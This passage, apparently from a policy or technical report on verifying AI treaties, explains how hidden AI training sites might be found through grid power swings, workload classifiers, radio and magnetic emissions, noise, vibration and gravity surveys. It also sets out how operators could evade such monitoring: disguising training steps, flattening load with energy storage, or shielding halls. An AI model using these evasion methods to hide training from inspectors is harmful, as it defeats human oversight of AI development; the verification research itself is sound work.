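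Mason County is also where the 2.2 GW request appeared in the power cooperative's records. Confidentiality agreements had kept the customer's name from the neighbours, but planning new transmission lines requires knowing the size and location of the load. Secrecy can still delay when a utility gets this information. Leaders in Tucson, Arizona, whose city utilities were to supply an Amazon project, complained that they were informed late because the county had signed a confidentiality agreement.

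These companies wanted to keep competitors and protesters away for a year or two, and most expected to announce their projects eventually. A government hiding its own facility could classify the utility's files permanently. An inspector would then have to compare the host's list of large customers with the substations visible in satellite images, and ask about any substation that appears to supply no customer on the list.

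## Power fluctuations that training sends into the grid

A training site's power draw can drop and recover hundreds of times in 15 minutes, because thousands of chips stop calculating at the same moment to exchange results. These swings are the most distinctive feature of the site's electricity use, but they are too fast for a billing meter to capture. They pass through the site's grid connection, so a utility can record them without entering the building.

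### Why the power swings

A training run repeats one step many thousands of times. Each chip runs the model forward on its own portion of the data to make predictions, then works backward to calculate how the model's internal numbers should change. The chips then combine their results, update the model and begin the next step. In synchronous training, every chip must wait for the slowest one before the next step can begin.

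Choukse, Warrier and colleagues at Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia published power readings from a large training job on racks of H100s in *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (2025). They found that chips draw close to their rated maximum power while calculating and can drop close to idle power while exchanging results. Each cycle lasts from less than a second to tens of seconds, depending on the job. Most of the fluctuation in their readings is between 0.2 and 3 hertz (Hz, cycles per second).

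The depth of the dips in power between batches varies. *AI Load Dynamics* (2025) reports that chips often still draw 60–70% of peak power during these dips, because they don't slow down fully for such a short wait. Software that exchanges some results while the chips are still calculating also makes the dips shallower. Power falls to near idle when the job pauses at a checkpoint to save a copy of the model, or when a hardware failure stops the run. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) reports that the high-power phase of this slow cycle can also contain a faster ripple of 5 to 30 Hz.

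Other computing fluctuates too, but servers doing unrelated jobs mostly cancel each other out. If N servers each swing by the same amount, the total swing is:

*in step: N × swing per server*

*independently: about √N × swing per server*

A 100 MW site might hold 7,000 servers with eight H100s each. If each server's power swings by 3 kW, the site's total swings by 21 MW if the servers move in step, but only about 0.25 MW if they vary independently. For this reason, Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026) distinguishes training from inference (answering users), which does not create similar patterns.

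### A 100 MW example

Suppose a site draws 100 MW while its chips calculate, but drops to 80 MW for 0.75 seconds of every 2.5 seconds. Its power draw then dips by 20% about 35,000 times a day, a frequency of 0.4 Hz.

A regional grid handles much bigger changes than 20 MW. When England played Germany at Euro 2020, demand in England and Wales jumped by about 1 GW at half-time as viewers switched on their kettles, according to NVIDIA's *Blowing Off Steam*. If the jump took three minutes, demand rose by 5.6 MW per second. A 100 GW grid whose load climbs by 20 GW over a four-hour morning changes by 1.4 MW per second. The training site can shed its 20 MW in about 50 milliseconds, a rate of 400 MW per second. Power stations can't follow a change that fast, so the grid's spinning generators absorb it by speeding up very slightly:

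*frequency change per second = mains frequency × power imbalance ÷ (2 × energy stored in the generators)*

If the generators on the 100 GW grid store four seconds' worth of output, or 400 gigajoules, a 20 MW drop raises the frequency by 0.0015 Hz per second, reaching a total of about 0.001 Hz by the end of the dip. Mains frequency routinely varies by more than ten times as much, so nobody would notice a single dip. But an analyst can detect a regular signal by averaging many cycles, because random noise shrinks with the square root of their number. An hour of 0.4 Hz swings contains 1,440 cycles, enough to reduce the noise by a factor of 38, provided the rhythm stays steady.

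### Tracing a swing to its source

Utilities already own suitable sensors, called phasor measurement units. Each unit records the size and timing of the voltage and current waves, usually 30 or 60 times a second, and stamps each reading with satellite time, so engineers can compare readings from substations hundreds of kilometres apart. *Measurement Adequacy for Monitoring Data Center Oscillations* (Chatterjee, Follum and colleagues, 2026) concludes that these units work very well between 0.1 and 2 Hz, which covers most of the training cycle. Their measurements of faster swings are too small because their filters remove part of the signal. Recorders that keep the whole waveform avoid this but produce far more data. *Does Synchrophasor Attenuation Preclude Detection of High-Frequency Oscillations?* (2026) shows in simulations that standard units can still detect fast swings if the software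 searches narrow frequency bands, although the measured size is wrong.

The best real example of tracing power swings to their source comes from Dominion Energy, which serves Northern Virginia's data centres. In July 2025 one of its lines failed, and power on the line that took over the load swung by 10–15 MW, setting off overload alarms. The swings at first looked like grid instability. *Discerning Real-World Data Center Load Behavior* (Mishra, Pudasaini et al., 2026) reports that they repeated at 0.40 Hz and, among the several substations compared, were strongest at one of two feeds to a 100 MW data centre.

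A line that carries a power swing can look much like the source of the swing, so the engineers also compared the timing of changes in power and voltage. This confirmed that the data centre was driving the swings. It had been doing so before the line failed, but the pattern became obvious when the failure pushed the area's electricity onto a single line.

The same case suggests that the signal fades quickly upstream. At the next large substation, the swings spread across several lines and transformers, and the nearest power station, with a capacity of 700 MW, showed no relevant response. Dominion was looking for harm to generators, so a dedicated search for fainter traces might detect the swings farther away. Dominion also had a recorder at the data centre's own substation. An inspector would have to request that access, and an outside observer would not get it.

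Power swings can travel much farther if they match one of the grid's natural frequencies. In January 2019, a faulty power plant in Florida caused an oscillation across the grid of the eastern United States that stopped only when operators took the plant offline. Choukse and colleagues put the plant's power swing at about 200 MW and warn that large training jobs could exceed it. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025) simulated data centres whose demand varies at about 1 Hz and found groups of generators in different areas swinging against each other. An observer in a neighbouring country on the same grid might detect such an oscillation from a wall socket, but would need sensors inside the network to find its source. A site that runs on its own turbines without a grid connection sends no fluctuations into the public grid.

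A power swing that engineers trace to a data centre may not come from its computers. Mishra, Vanfretti and colleagues (2025) studied a 14.7–14.8 Hz oscillation from another part of Dominion's grid. According to *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla, 2026), a review of how data centres behave on the grid, the data centre's owner later confirmed that the oscillation came from the input stage of its uninterruptible power supplies, the battery systems that take over when the voltage dips.

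### Distorted waves and the Whisker Labs dispute

The mains voltage should follow a smooth wave, 60 times a second in North America. Power supplies that draw current in pulses add harmonics, which are components at multiples of the mains frequency, such as 120 or 180 Hz. A training swing instead adds a component on either side of the mains frequency:

*added components = mains frequency ± swing frequency*

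At a Meta data centre in 2017, engineers measured components at 49 and 71 Hz, 11 Hz either side of the 60 Hz mains frequency. Cheerla attributes them to an interaction between the servers' power supplies and the building's wiring. Components between multiples of the mains frequency are called interharmonics. They can help to locate a source because phasor data alone are ambiguous. *Locating Power System Oscillation Sources by Extracting Interharmonics from Synchrophasor Data* (2026) explains that in data sampled 60 times a second, extra components at 15, 45 and 75 Hz all look like a 15 Hz oscillation.

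Ordinary harmonics are poor evidence that a facility is running AI. Phone chargers, LED lamps, motor drives and solar inverters all produce them, and a server's power supply distorts the AC waveform regardless of what the server is computing.

In December 2024 Bloomberg reported a link between data centres and distorted power in people's homes. Its analysis used readings from about a million household sensors that Whisker Labs sells to detect fire hazards. More than three quarters of the highly distorted readings came from within 50 miles (80 km) of significant data centre activity. Commonwealth Edison, the utility that serves Chicago, disputed the accuracy of the findings and the assumptions behind them.

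The geographic pattern is weak evidence that data centres cause the distortion. Cities have many data centres, but they also have most of the other equipment that distorts power, and a sensor in a living room picks up distortion from the house and its neighbours. A convincing test would compare readings on the same lines before and after a data centre opened. Even if Bloomberg was right, a search radius of 80 km would be little help in finding an undeclared site.

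### Loads that suddenly vanish

Grid authorities have recorded data centres disconnecting suddenly, which affects the grid much more than the training cycle does. When a fault makes the voltage dip, a data centre's protection system may switch the whole building to batteries and then to backup generators. On 10 July 2024, a fault on a 230 kV line in Northern Virginia made the voltage dip several times, and data centres drawing about 1,500 MW disconnected for hours. A similar event in February 2025 removed about 1,800 MW of load. On 22 July 2026, about 3,800 MW disconnected after a single fault that the line's protection had cleared correctly. The first disconnections raised the voltage at other data centres, which made more of them switch over, and grid frequency reached 60.092 Hz, according to Cheerla.

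A domestic grid controller can use these events to look for data centers at no extra cost, because it can see which loads disappear after a fault. Many facilities disconnect only after a set number of voltage dips, often three, and those that have started their generators typically can't reconnect for 20 to 30 minutes. A supposed cold store that behaved this way would be worth inspecting.

However, the test doesn't distinguish AI from other computing, and its results are inconsistent. In Texas, 28 of the 32 recorded events of at least 100 MW involved cryptocurrency mines, and none involved a conventional data centre. One site in Virginia dropped about a fifth of its load during one dip and all of it during a shallower, slightly longer one. A site on another utility's grid stayed connected through four dips because its equipment counted them differently.

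The behaviour should also become rarer. Since August 2026, Texas has required large computing loads to stay connected through specified dips. In October the board of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability rules for the continent's grids, adopted its first standards for such loads, but they are not yet enforceable.

### What the pattern identifies

A regular swing of several megawatts at about 1 Hz is unusual, but it isn't unique to training. *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) reports that a Texas reliability official compared AI data centres to steel mills, with their "very fast, very large ramps". Dominion's engineers traced the 0.40 Hz swings to a data centre but did not establish what its computers were doing.

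Three recent studies try to identify the work itself. They measured, or simulated, power at very different points.

| Study | Where it measures | Main result | Hardest disguise tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* | The chip's own counters, once a second | 98% accuracy on average across 20 disguises | 43% |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | A probe on one chip's power cables | 97% accuracy | 48–88%; at least 98% with an extra rule |
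| Kimpson and colleagues | A simulated meter for a whole facility | At least 96% of training runs detected in five minutes | 27% in five minutes; 87% over a day |

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) uses nine counters that every recent Nvidia chip already provides, including power, temperature and memory use. Reading them takes almost no extra resources, but the operator controls the software that reads them and could replay old values while running something else.

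Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided this problem by clamping an external probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of work. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI computing with 97% accuracy on models it had not been trained on. Training stood out mainly because the chip's power drops briefly when it updates the model, a step whose speed is limited by moving data. Four attempts to disguise training as inference cut training speed by 28–69%. The hardest to detect updated only a small add-on to the model and mixed those updates with real inference.

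The accuracy is impressive, but the setup is very different from monitoring power at a substation. A treaty body would need a probe on the cables of each chip it wanted to check. All the recordings also came from one chip in one laboratory.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, ask whether a single meter outside the operator's control would be enough. The obvious approach is to look for one sharp peak in the range of frequencies, but the rhythm of a real run drifts as chips overheat or network links slow down. Their program therefore cuts a five-minute recording into 36 overlapping pieces and works out which frequencies stand out in each. It then looks for the path through the pieces with the best score:

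*score = (total contrast along the path − a penalty for each change of frequency) ÷ number of pieces*

A drifting rhythm scores well because the path can follow it as its frequency changes, while random noise rarely stands out at neighbouring frequencies for long. When the frequency drifted by 0.4 Hz, the program found every simulated training run, while a test for a fixed peak found 23%. The meter must take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. Industrial power meters can easily do this, but billing requires far less.

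Extreme variation in the amount of work per step was the only one of eight disguises that hid many of the runs. Its strongest form hid runs in 73% of five-minute recordings, but combining a day of recordings still exposed 87% of runs. Training a small model to the same quality with this disguise also took 93% more computing. Nobody knows whether the increase would be the same for a model thousands of times larger.

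Combining recordings also reduces false alarms. At the 1% false-alarm rate used for single recordings, a site that isn't training AI would trigger about three alarms a day. The combined test limits the chance of any false alarm to about 0.1% per site, if real facilities behave like the simulated ones.

The training half of the simulation follows published measurements, but the researchers built the inference half themselves and had no recordings to check it against. Their program detects training by its regular schedule, which large batches of inference could also have. An alarm also wouldn't show whether a training run was large enough for the treaty to forbid it.

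In Dominion's data, the frequency of the data centre's power swings changed over a year from 0.7 Hz to mostly 0.2 Hz, with some time at 0.4 Hz. The program searches between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz, so it would miss a pure 0.2 Hz swing, although it might still detect the site from multiples of that frequency. An inspector could widen the search but would need longer recordings.

In 2024, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* judged that identifying workloads from power use would probably be difficult against a state, but easier if inspectors had temporary access to the state's code. The newer studies make the method look considerably more promising inside a declared data centre. They give much less support for using it to find undeclared ones, because none identified training from measurements on the grid.

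### Smoothing the swings

Smoothing equipment is not evidence of secrecy, because power swings strain equipment and can break a utility's rules, so operators have other reasons to remove them. Southern Company, a utility group in the southeastern United States, limits fluctuations to 10 MW at frequencies from 0.1 to 5 Hz and to 2.5 MW from 5 to 55 Hz. The main component of the swing in the 100 MW example has an amplitude of about 10 MW, so even that modest site would be at the limit.

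The simplest way to smooth these fluctuations is to run filler work on idle chips. Choukse and colleagues built a program called Firefly that starts unneeded matrix multiplications whenever activity drops and stops them when training resumes. It slowed training by less than 5%. Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* reports that the company uses similar filler work on its own machines.

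Newer chips can do this without extra software. Nvidia's GB200 has settings that limit how fast power can rise or fall and set a minimum power level during a run. In a simulation based on the H100 readings, a floor at 90% of rated power increased energy use by 10.5%. For the 100 MW example, that would cost about $5 million a year at $60 per megawatt-hour, which is very little compared with the billions of dollars the site costs to build. The floor would also increase the site's average power draw and waste heat. Power could still fluctuate between the 90% floor and brief peaks of 110%.

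The feature also wears out. Oracle says it lasts one to two years, depending on use, while Choukse and colleagues call its expected life reasonable compared with a chip's usual five years. Both sources may have had an interest in their answer, since Oracle was explaining why it preferred its own software and the other team included Nvidia staff. Experience in large data centres will be needed to show how long the feature lasts.

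Storage wastes much less energy. In the example, average power is 94 MW, so a store has to absorb 14 MW during each dip and return it before the next:

*14 MW × 0.75 s = 10.5 million joules, or 2.9 kilowatt-hours*

An electric car's battery holds about twenty times as much. But the store must handle 14 MW and repeat the cycle 35,000 times a day, which would soon wear out an ordinary battery. Capacitors suit this better because they store charge without a chemical reaction. Nvidia's GB300 racks combine built-in energy storage with a power cap and deliberate power burning, according to the company's *How New GB300 NVL72 Features Provide Steady Power for AI*. Longer interruptions need much more storage. A 60 MW drop that lasts 30 seconds, as might happen at a checkpoint, involves 500 kilowatt-hours. For this reason, Choukse and colleagues recommend storage in the racks for the regular cycle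 and chip settings for the rare large changes.

Partly smoothing a facility's power draw reduces the total fluctuation but doesn't always reduce oscillations on the grid, whose natural frequencies shift as conditions change (*Adaptive Grid-Mode-Aware Hybrid Energy Storage Control for AI Data Center Oscillation Mitigation*, 2026). A small remaining swing at one of those frequencies could still travel far through the grid.

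But an operator could, at modest cost, install enough storage to keep the load on the grid nearly flat, and a search based on phasor data would then fail. Kimpson and colleagues did not simulate this case, but they suggest placing a meter between the storage and the chips, where the power still swings. A meter on the storage itself would also work, since the storage has to charge and discharge in time with the training. If the storage is inside the racks, an inspector would have to put the meter there too.

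## Radio emissions, magnetic fields, sound and vibration

During a training run, fluctuating current in the facility's cables produces a changing magnetic field, and the chips emit weak radio waves. An inspector can detect both without touching the host's equipment, and can also measure the noise and vibration of the cooling plant. Koopmanschap and Barten call such sensing "a confirmation tool, not a search tool" because these signatures fade quickly with distance.

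### What radiates

Any changing current produces electric and magnetic fields. Processors, memory and the power converters beside them switch on and off hundreds of thousands to billions of times a second, and the wiring around them acts as a small antenna. Cables, transformers and busbars (solid metal bars that carry large currents inside a building) produce fields at the mains frequency of 50 or 60 Hz, with weaker harmonics up to several thousand hertz.

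How fast a field fades depends on its wavelength, which is the speed of light divided by the frequency. Within about a sixth of a wavelength, most of the field's energy flows back into the source every cycle, and the field weakens steeply with distance. Farther out, the energy has left as radiation and fades more slowly. At 5 GHz (5 billion hertz) the changeover comes 1 cm from the source. At 50 Hz the wavelength is 6,000 km and the changeover comes at about 950 km, so even a satellite 500 km up is still in the steep zone. For a distance r:

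*radio waves: field strength falls as 1/r*

*cables carrying balanced currents: magnetic field falls as 1/r²*

*transformers and coils: magnetic field falls as 1/r³*

The currents in a three-phase supply add up to zero at every moment, so their magnetic fields mostly cancel at a distance. The combined field therefore falls off faster than the field of a single long wire, which falls as 1/r.

### From the fence to orbit

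American rules limit the radio noise of a commercial server to 300 microvolts per metre (µV/m) at a distance of 10 m, measured in a slice of spectrum 1 MHz wide at frequencies above 960 MHz. That fixes how much power it can radiate in the slice:

*radiated power = (field strength × distance)² ÷ 30*

*(0.0003 V/m × 10 m)² ÷ 30 = 0.0000003 W*

A server that draws 10,000 watts may radiate less than a millionth of a watt in each megahertz of spectrum. A 100 MW site might have 7,000 such servers. Their clocks are not aligned, so their powers add up to at most about 2 milliwatts per megahertz. A Wi-Fi router at full power puts about 5 milliwatts into each megahertz of its channel.

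For the magnetic field of a supply line, a rough formula gives the answer in nanotesla (nT, billionths of a tesla), with the current in amperes and both distances in metres:

*magnetic field ≈ 200 × current × spacing of the conductors ÷ r²*

A 100 MW site supplied at 138 kV draws 420 amperes. The conductors of an overhead line might be 4 m apart, and those of an underground cable 20 cm apart.

| Source | At 10 m | At 1 km | At 500 km | Typical background on the ground |
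|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio: one server at the legal limit | 300 µV/m | 3 µV/m | 0.006 µV/m | 15 µV/m (a simple receiver's own noise at 1 GHz) |
| Radio: 7,000 such servers | – | 250 µV/m | 0.5 µV/m | 15 µV/m |
| Radio: one Wi-Fi router | 39,000 µV/m | 390 µV/m | 0.8 µV/m | 15 µV/m |
| Magnetic: overhead line | 3,400 nT | 0.34 nT | 0.000001 nT | Tens of nT in a home |
| Magnetic: underground cable | 170 nT | 0.017 nT | Less than 0.0000001 nT | Tens of nT in a home |

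The radio figures are for signals travelling through open space. Racks and walls weaken the signal, often cutting its field strength by a factor of ten or more, and most servers emit less than the legal limit. An inspector at the fence would still have a good chance of measuring radio noise from a large unshielded site.

A satellite 500 km up, with a dish whose effective collecting area is 10 square metres, would receive at most about 7 × 10⁻¹⁵ watts from the whole site, less than twice the receiver's own noise. A better receiver or a larger dish could make the signal clearer against that noise, but would not remove interference from other electronics. The emission limit for home equipment is a quarter of the power allowed for a server, so 28,000 household devices at their limit would emit as much as the site's 7,000 servers, and a satellite beam several kilometres wide can easily cover that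 many. The site might just stand out in an empty desert, but a photograph would reveal it there much more cheaply.

The magnetic field is most useful right beside the cable. It is proportional to the current, so when the site's power dips by 20% during a training step, the field dips by 20% too. An inspector with a coil near the supply cable could record these changes without relying on the host's meter, unless energy storage further along the line had already smoothed the current. The method also works at a site that generates its own power. At 1 km, the field is 0.34 nT, which good instruments can still measure. *Uncommon Electromagnetic Radiations* (Wu, Zhang and Xie, 2022) describes measurements at a Chinese substation with a coil that can measure fields about two thousand times weaker. However, every other cable in the district produces a field at the same frequency, which makes the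 site's own field hard to isolate.

### Eavesdropping on machines

Intelligence agencies have studied stray emissions since the Second World War, mainly as a way to read secret messages. The US National Security Agency gave its programme against the threat the cover name TEMPEST. The agency's declassified history, *TEMPEST*, reports that a Bell Laboratories researcher testing an encryption device noticed a spike on an oscilloscope in a distant part of the lab each time the machine advanced. He found he could read the original message from the spikes.

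The Army doubted that anyone could recover text from a cipher machine's emissions outside a laboratory. Bell's engineers set up in a New York building about 80 feet (24 m) across the street from an Army cipher centre and recorded its signals for an hour. Three or four hours later they had about 75% of the text. NSA puts the range of such emissions at half a mile or more through the air in some cases, and a mile or more along power lines, telephone lines or water pipes.

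Bell Labs proposed shielding the machine, filtering the wires that leave it, and masking its signals with others. The Army rejected the shielded version, partly because the enclosure trapped heat and made maintenance difficult. Later rules required cipher centres to control the ground for 200 feet (61 m) in every direction or to run at least ten teletypewriters at once. The agency admits that the 200-foot distance was arbitrary and was chosen because most stations could manage it.

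Emissions from tens of thousands of chips in a hall mask one another far more than those from ten teletypewriters in a room, so an eavesdropper outside has little hope of following a single chip. But an inspector needs much less information than an eavesdropper. Synchronous training should also undo part of the masking, because the chips all pause together and the total radio noise should fall with each pause. This is a prediction from physics, and the closest experimental tests used single graphics cards.

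In *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?*, Maia et al. (2021) held a $3 magnetic field sensor against a graphics card's power cable and recovered the detailed structure of the neural network the card was running. This works because a network runs layer by layer, and each kind of layer draws current in its own pattern, which changes the magnetic field around the cable. The sensor has to be within millimetres of the cable.

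Radio waves carry farther, and Zhan, Zhang and colleagues showed in *Graphics Peeping Unit* that many Nvidia and AMD graphics cards leak information through them. Xiao, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Peering Inside the Black-Box*, tuned a receiver to 5 GHz, just below the Wi-Fi band, and recorded 141,000 runs of neural networks on five consumer cards. The memory clock and other parts of a card emit a continuous signal whose strength changes as the network reads and writes memory. Software used these changes to identify the number and types of layers with 97.6% overall accuracy.

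On one card, accuracy fell from above 86.7% at 5 m to 42.3% at 7 m. Received power only halves between those distances in open space, so the method fails abruptly once the signal nears the noise level. A concrete wall lowered the accuracy of estimates of layer settings, such as filter size, only from 88.4% to 85.7%. A busy Wi-Fi router 1 m from the computer reduced accuracy more. In a preliminary test, a dish antenna extended the range beyond 10 m.

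Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026), in *Kraken*, tried to recover a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. With a probe directly above a small Nvidia chip, they extracted all 288 weights in one layer of a tiny network. They also found that an RTX 4090's emissions leaked information to an antenna 100 cm away, behind glass. Their tests for traces of a single weight used 300,000 recordings. They suggest that greater distances would require a specialised antenna.

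They describe these measurements as far-field, using a standard formula for the distance at which an antenna's pattern settles:

*distance = 2 × (size of the source)² ÷ wavelength*

At a wavelength of 12 cm, the far field of a chip 2.5 cm wide begins about 1 cm away. But Horvath and colleagues concede that the chip may not be the part that radiates. If the whole 30 cm card radiates, the far field begins at 1.5 m, and even the 100 cm measurement was taken too close. This makes it risky to extrapolate from their results to the other side of a car park.

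These experiments tested cards running already trained models in ordinary computers or on a bench. None reproduced a training hall, where each server is a steel box in a steel rack among thousands like it. Xiao and colleagues expect to need several antennas to separate the signals of even a few chips that share one model. Their method can work without knowing which card the target uses, but it works best with that information. On cards of a different generation from the one it was trained on, it identified layers with an average accuracy of 70.5%. Such methods could help an inspector already inside a building check what a particular machine is doing, though probes on the machine's power cables, like the one Gargiulo and Kulp used, would give a cleaner signal.

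### Power lines recorded from orbit

Satellites can pick up fields from electricity networks. The French satellite DEMETER, which orbited at about 660 km from 2004 to 2010, recorded faint parallel lines in the radio spectrum, spaced 50 or 100 Hz apart over some countries and 60 or 120 Hz apart over others. Researchers call this power line harmonic radiation. Harmonics of a few thousand hertz have much shorter wavelengths than the mains frequency, so power lines radiate them more easily, and the Earth's magnetic field then guides them upward. *Theoretical analysis on affecting factors of power line harmonic radiation* (2019) calculates that less than 1 watt of radiated power may be enough to produce such lines.

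Two cases seem to connect the signal to a single installation. Wu and colleagues report that the DEMETER satellite had recorded no such radiation linked to the Yimin converter station in northern China before it opened on 28 September 2010. On 3 November the satellite recorded lines up to 27 decibels above the background, some at the frequencies that this type of converter produces. At the Shunyi substation near Beijing, the team measured harmonic fields of up to 0.93 nT on the ground in 2020 and found them hard to detect more than 500 m away. DEMETER had recorded similar radiation from orbit ten years earlier, but not at exactly the same frequencies.

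Yimin is the better evidence because it allows a before-and-after comparison. But it relies on one pass by a satellite that shut down five weeks later, and both installations handle gigawatts of power. The satellite was also about 515 km horizontally from Shunyi, so the team had to trace the magnetic field back to the ground to match the installation with its signal. The exact source of the radiation remains uncertain.

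Other surveys suggest that the method would not work for finding a data centre. *Power line harmonic radiation observed by satellite* reports 88 events in which the signal lasted 20 seconds on average, during which the satellite travelled 156 km. An area that wide can contain dozens of substations. *Research of the Effect Caused by Terrestrial Power Sources* found only 133 events above China in six and a half years of data.

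Němec, Parrot and Santolík (2015), in *Power line harmonic radiation observed by the DEMETER spacecraft at 50/60 Hz*, found stronger fields at the mains frequency over industrial regions, but at most a very weak drop at weekends. Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Study of factors influencing the occurrence rate of 60 Hz power line*, found no weekend drop over the United States, where demand normally falls by tens of gigawatts, and concluded that only large regional differences in consumption can be detected from orbit. An extra gigawatt of demand in an industrial region would therefore be too small to detect this way.

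A remote site offers better conditions. *Electromagnetic emissions by ZEVS transmitter and the “Northern transit” power transmission line* (Savelyeva, Pilipenko and colleagues, 2025) describes measurements by the Chinese satellite CSES over Russia's Kola Peninsula, where there are few power lines. The pattern of the 50 Hz field changed markedly as the satellite passed from one line to another. The magnetic fields measured 0.0005–0.0015 nT, hundreds of times more than the balanced line in the table would produce, probably because some current returns through the ground and makes the loop kilometres wide. The satellite also detected ZEVS, a powerful Russian transmitter, up to 2,300 km away. A data centre would be harder to recognise because it shares its frequency with the entire grid, whereas ZEVS transmits at 82 Hz.

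### Shielding

Engineers express the effect of a shield in decibels (dB):

*attenuation = 20 × log₁₀(field without the shield ÷ field with it)*

Every 20 dB of shielding reduces the field tenfold, so 80 dB reduces it by a factor of 10,000. Radio fields fall as 1/r, where r is the distance from the source, so the detection range shrinks by the same factor. A signal detectable at 1 km without shielding would be undetectable more than 10 cm from the shield.

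The US military has a standard for protecting command centres against the electromagnetic pulse of a high-altitude nuclear explosion. Baker explains in *MIL-STD-188-125-1, High-Altitude EMP Protection for Fixed Ground-Based Facilities* that it sets minimum performance and testing requirements for fixed facilities but leaves the design to the builder. It requires 80 dB of shielding between 10 MHz and 1 GHz, falling to 20 dB at 10 kHz. A building could meet the standard and still leak at 5 GHz, the frequency Xiao's team used. US specifications for rooms that handle secrets are stricter, requiring 100 dB up to 10 GHz.

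Such a shield is usually a continuous shell of welded steel, with a filter on every wire and narrow metal tubes wherever air or water passes through. A hall for 100 MW of recent chips might measure 150 by 100 m and stand 10 m high, so its floor, walls and roof would total 35,000 square metres. At an assumed round figure of $1,000 per square metre, the shell would cost $35 million, about 1% of the $3.8 billion site cost estimated with Epoch AI's cost model. Even at three times that price, shielding would be one of the cheaper ways to remove a signature.

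Radio shielding does not hide a facility's larger signatures. The filters have to let the mains current through and the pipes have to carry out the heat, so 100 MW of power still enters the building and leaves as heat. Steel a few millimetres thick also blocks 50 Hz magnetic fields much less effectively than radio waves, and it does not reduce the field from the supply cable outside. An inspector who measured no radio noise beside a building that draws 100 MW would have a good reason to ask why, although protection against a nuclear electromagnetic pulse would be a legitimate explanation.

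### Noise

Most of a data centre's outdoor noise comes from fans, compressors and, if it has them, turbines or diesel generators. Transformers hum because their steel cores change length slightly twice in every mains cycle, which produces a tone at 100 or 120 Hz. Neighbours often notice these sounds before anyone publishes a document about the facility, as they did in Southaven. Residents of Chandler, Arizona, complained for years about a hum from a CyrusOne data centre, and the company eventually wrapped its chillers in acoustic blankets.

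The distance over which a site is audible follows from its sound power. Over open ground:

*sound level = sound power level − 20 × log₁₀(distance in metres) − 8*

A large air-cooled chiller might have a sound power level of 100 dB, which gives 72 dB at 10 m, about as loud as a vacuum cleaner. Eighty of them, enough for roughly 100 MW, have a combined sound power level of 119 dB. The level at 1 km would be 51 dB, or about 46 dB after the air has absorbed some of the sound. People would hear this on a quiet night in the country, where the background may be 30 dB, but not beside a motorway.

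Low-frequency sound travels farthest because air absorbs very little of it and walls block it poorly. Ordinary noise readings understate it because they usually use the dB(A) scale, which approximates human hearing by subtracting about 19 dB at 100 Hz and 30 dB at 50 Hz. An inspector would therefore record the whole spectrum and look for steady tones from fans and transformers that continue day and night. These tones show that large machines are running, but a cold-storage warehouse or a bitcoin mine can produce the same ones.

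Fan noise rises with roughly the fifth power of speed, so halving a fan's speed makes it about 15 dB quieter. The fan then moves only half as much air, so the site needs twice as many fans, and the extra fans make the site easier to recognise from above.

### Vibration and the search below ground

Rotating machines also shake the ground. The vibration travels mostly along the surface, so spreading weakens it slowly, but soil and rock absorb high frequencies much faster than low ones. In moderately firm ground, absorption might cut a 30 Hz vibration from a compressor to about a third of its strength every 500 m, while a 3 Hz vibration would travel 5 km before weakening as much. Very large, slow machines can therefore be a nuisance far away. Britain restricts wind farms within 50 km of its seismic station at Eskdalemuir, in Scotland, because their vibrations would hide the weak signals the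 station is there to detect.

Cooling machinery is smaller and faster, so a range of several hundred metres to perhaps 2 km is more realistic. Ordinary spring mounts reduce it further. A machine that turns 30 times a second on springs with a natural frequency of 3 Hz passes on only about 1% of its vibrating force. Koopmanschap and Barten consider seismic sensing especially helpful for underground sites, which cameras can't see, but acknowledge that damping could prevent detection. Excavation is harder to quieten, and seismic networks routinely record quarry blasts tens of kilometres away.

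Rock blocks the chips' radio waves within metres but barely weakens magnetic fields at mains frequency. In rock of moderate resistivity, a 50 Hz field penetrates about 2 km before absorption reduces it to about a third. The field weakens much sooner from spreading out, so a coil on the surface might detect a buried facility's supply cables from a few hundred metres away if no other power lines were near.

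Two other methods work even when the machines are off. A magnetometer detects the way steel distorts the Earth's magnetic field. A tonne of iron produces a disturbance of about 1 nT at 30 m, and because the effect falls as 1/r³, a thousand tonnes produce the same disturbance at 300 m. A gravimeter detects missing rock:

*change in gravity = gravitational constant × missing mass ÷ depth²*

Digging a cavern of 100 by 50 by 10 m removes about 130,000 tonnes of rock. If the cavern's centre is 100 m down, gravity directly above it is weaker by about 90 parts in a billion. Good field instruments can resolve differences of 5 to 10 parts in a billion. At 300 m the change is only 10 parts in a billion, and natural variations in rock density can easily cause a change that large.

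| Method | What it detects | Rough range | Main source of confusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seismometers, during construction | Blasting | Tens of kilometres | Quarries and mines |
| Seismometers, during operation | Compressors, pumps, fans | Hundreds of metres to 2 km | Traffic, other machinery |
| Mains-frequency coils | Supply cables | A few hundred metres | Other power lines |
| Magnetometers | 1,000 tonnes of steel | About 300 m | Pipelines, magnetic rock |
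| Gravimeters | A cavern of 50,000 m³ | 100–300 m | Caves, hills, uneven rock |
| Ground-penetrating radar | Cavities, buried structures | A few metres in wet clay, tens of metres in dry rock | Water and rock layers |

Arms control already has a model for using these instruments. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which has not entered into force, would let inspectors listen for aftershocks and map magnetic and gravity fields in an area of up to 1,000 square kilometres. Inspectors would have to take about 11,000 gravity readings to cover that whole area at 300 m spacing, so they would first need satellite images, seismic records or a tip to narrow the search.

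## Combining weak evidence, and the record with secret enrichment plants

Cold-storage warehouses, smelters and bitcoin mines have many of the same signatures as an AI training facility, and any large country has far more of them than it could have hidden training sites. A searcher therefore has to combine several weak signs. The strength of the combined evidence depends on how rare hidden sites are and on whether the same ordinary buildings show every sign.

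### Why most alarms are false

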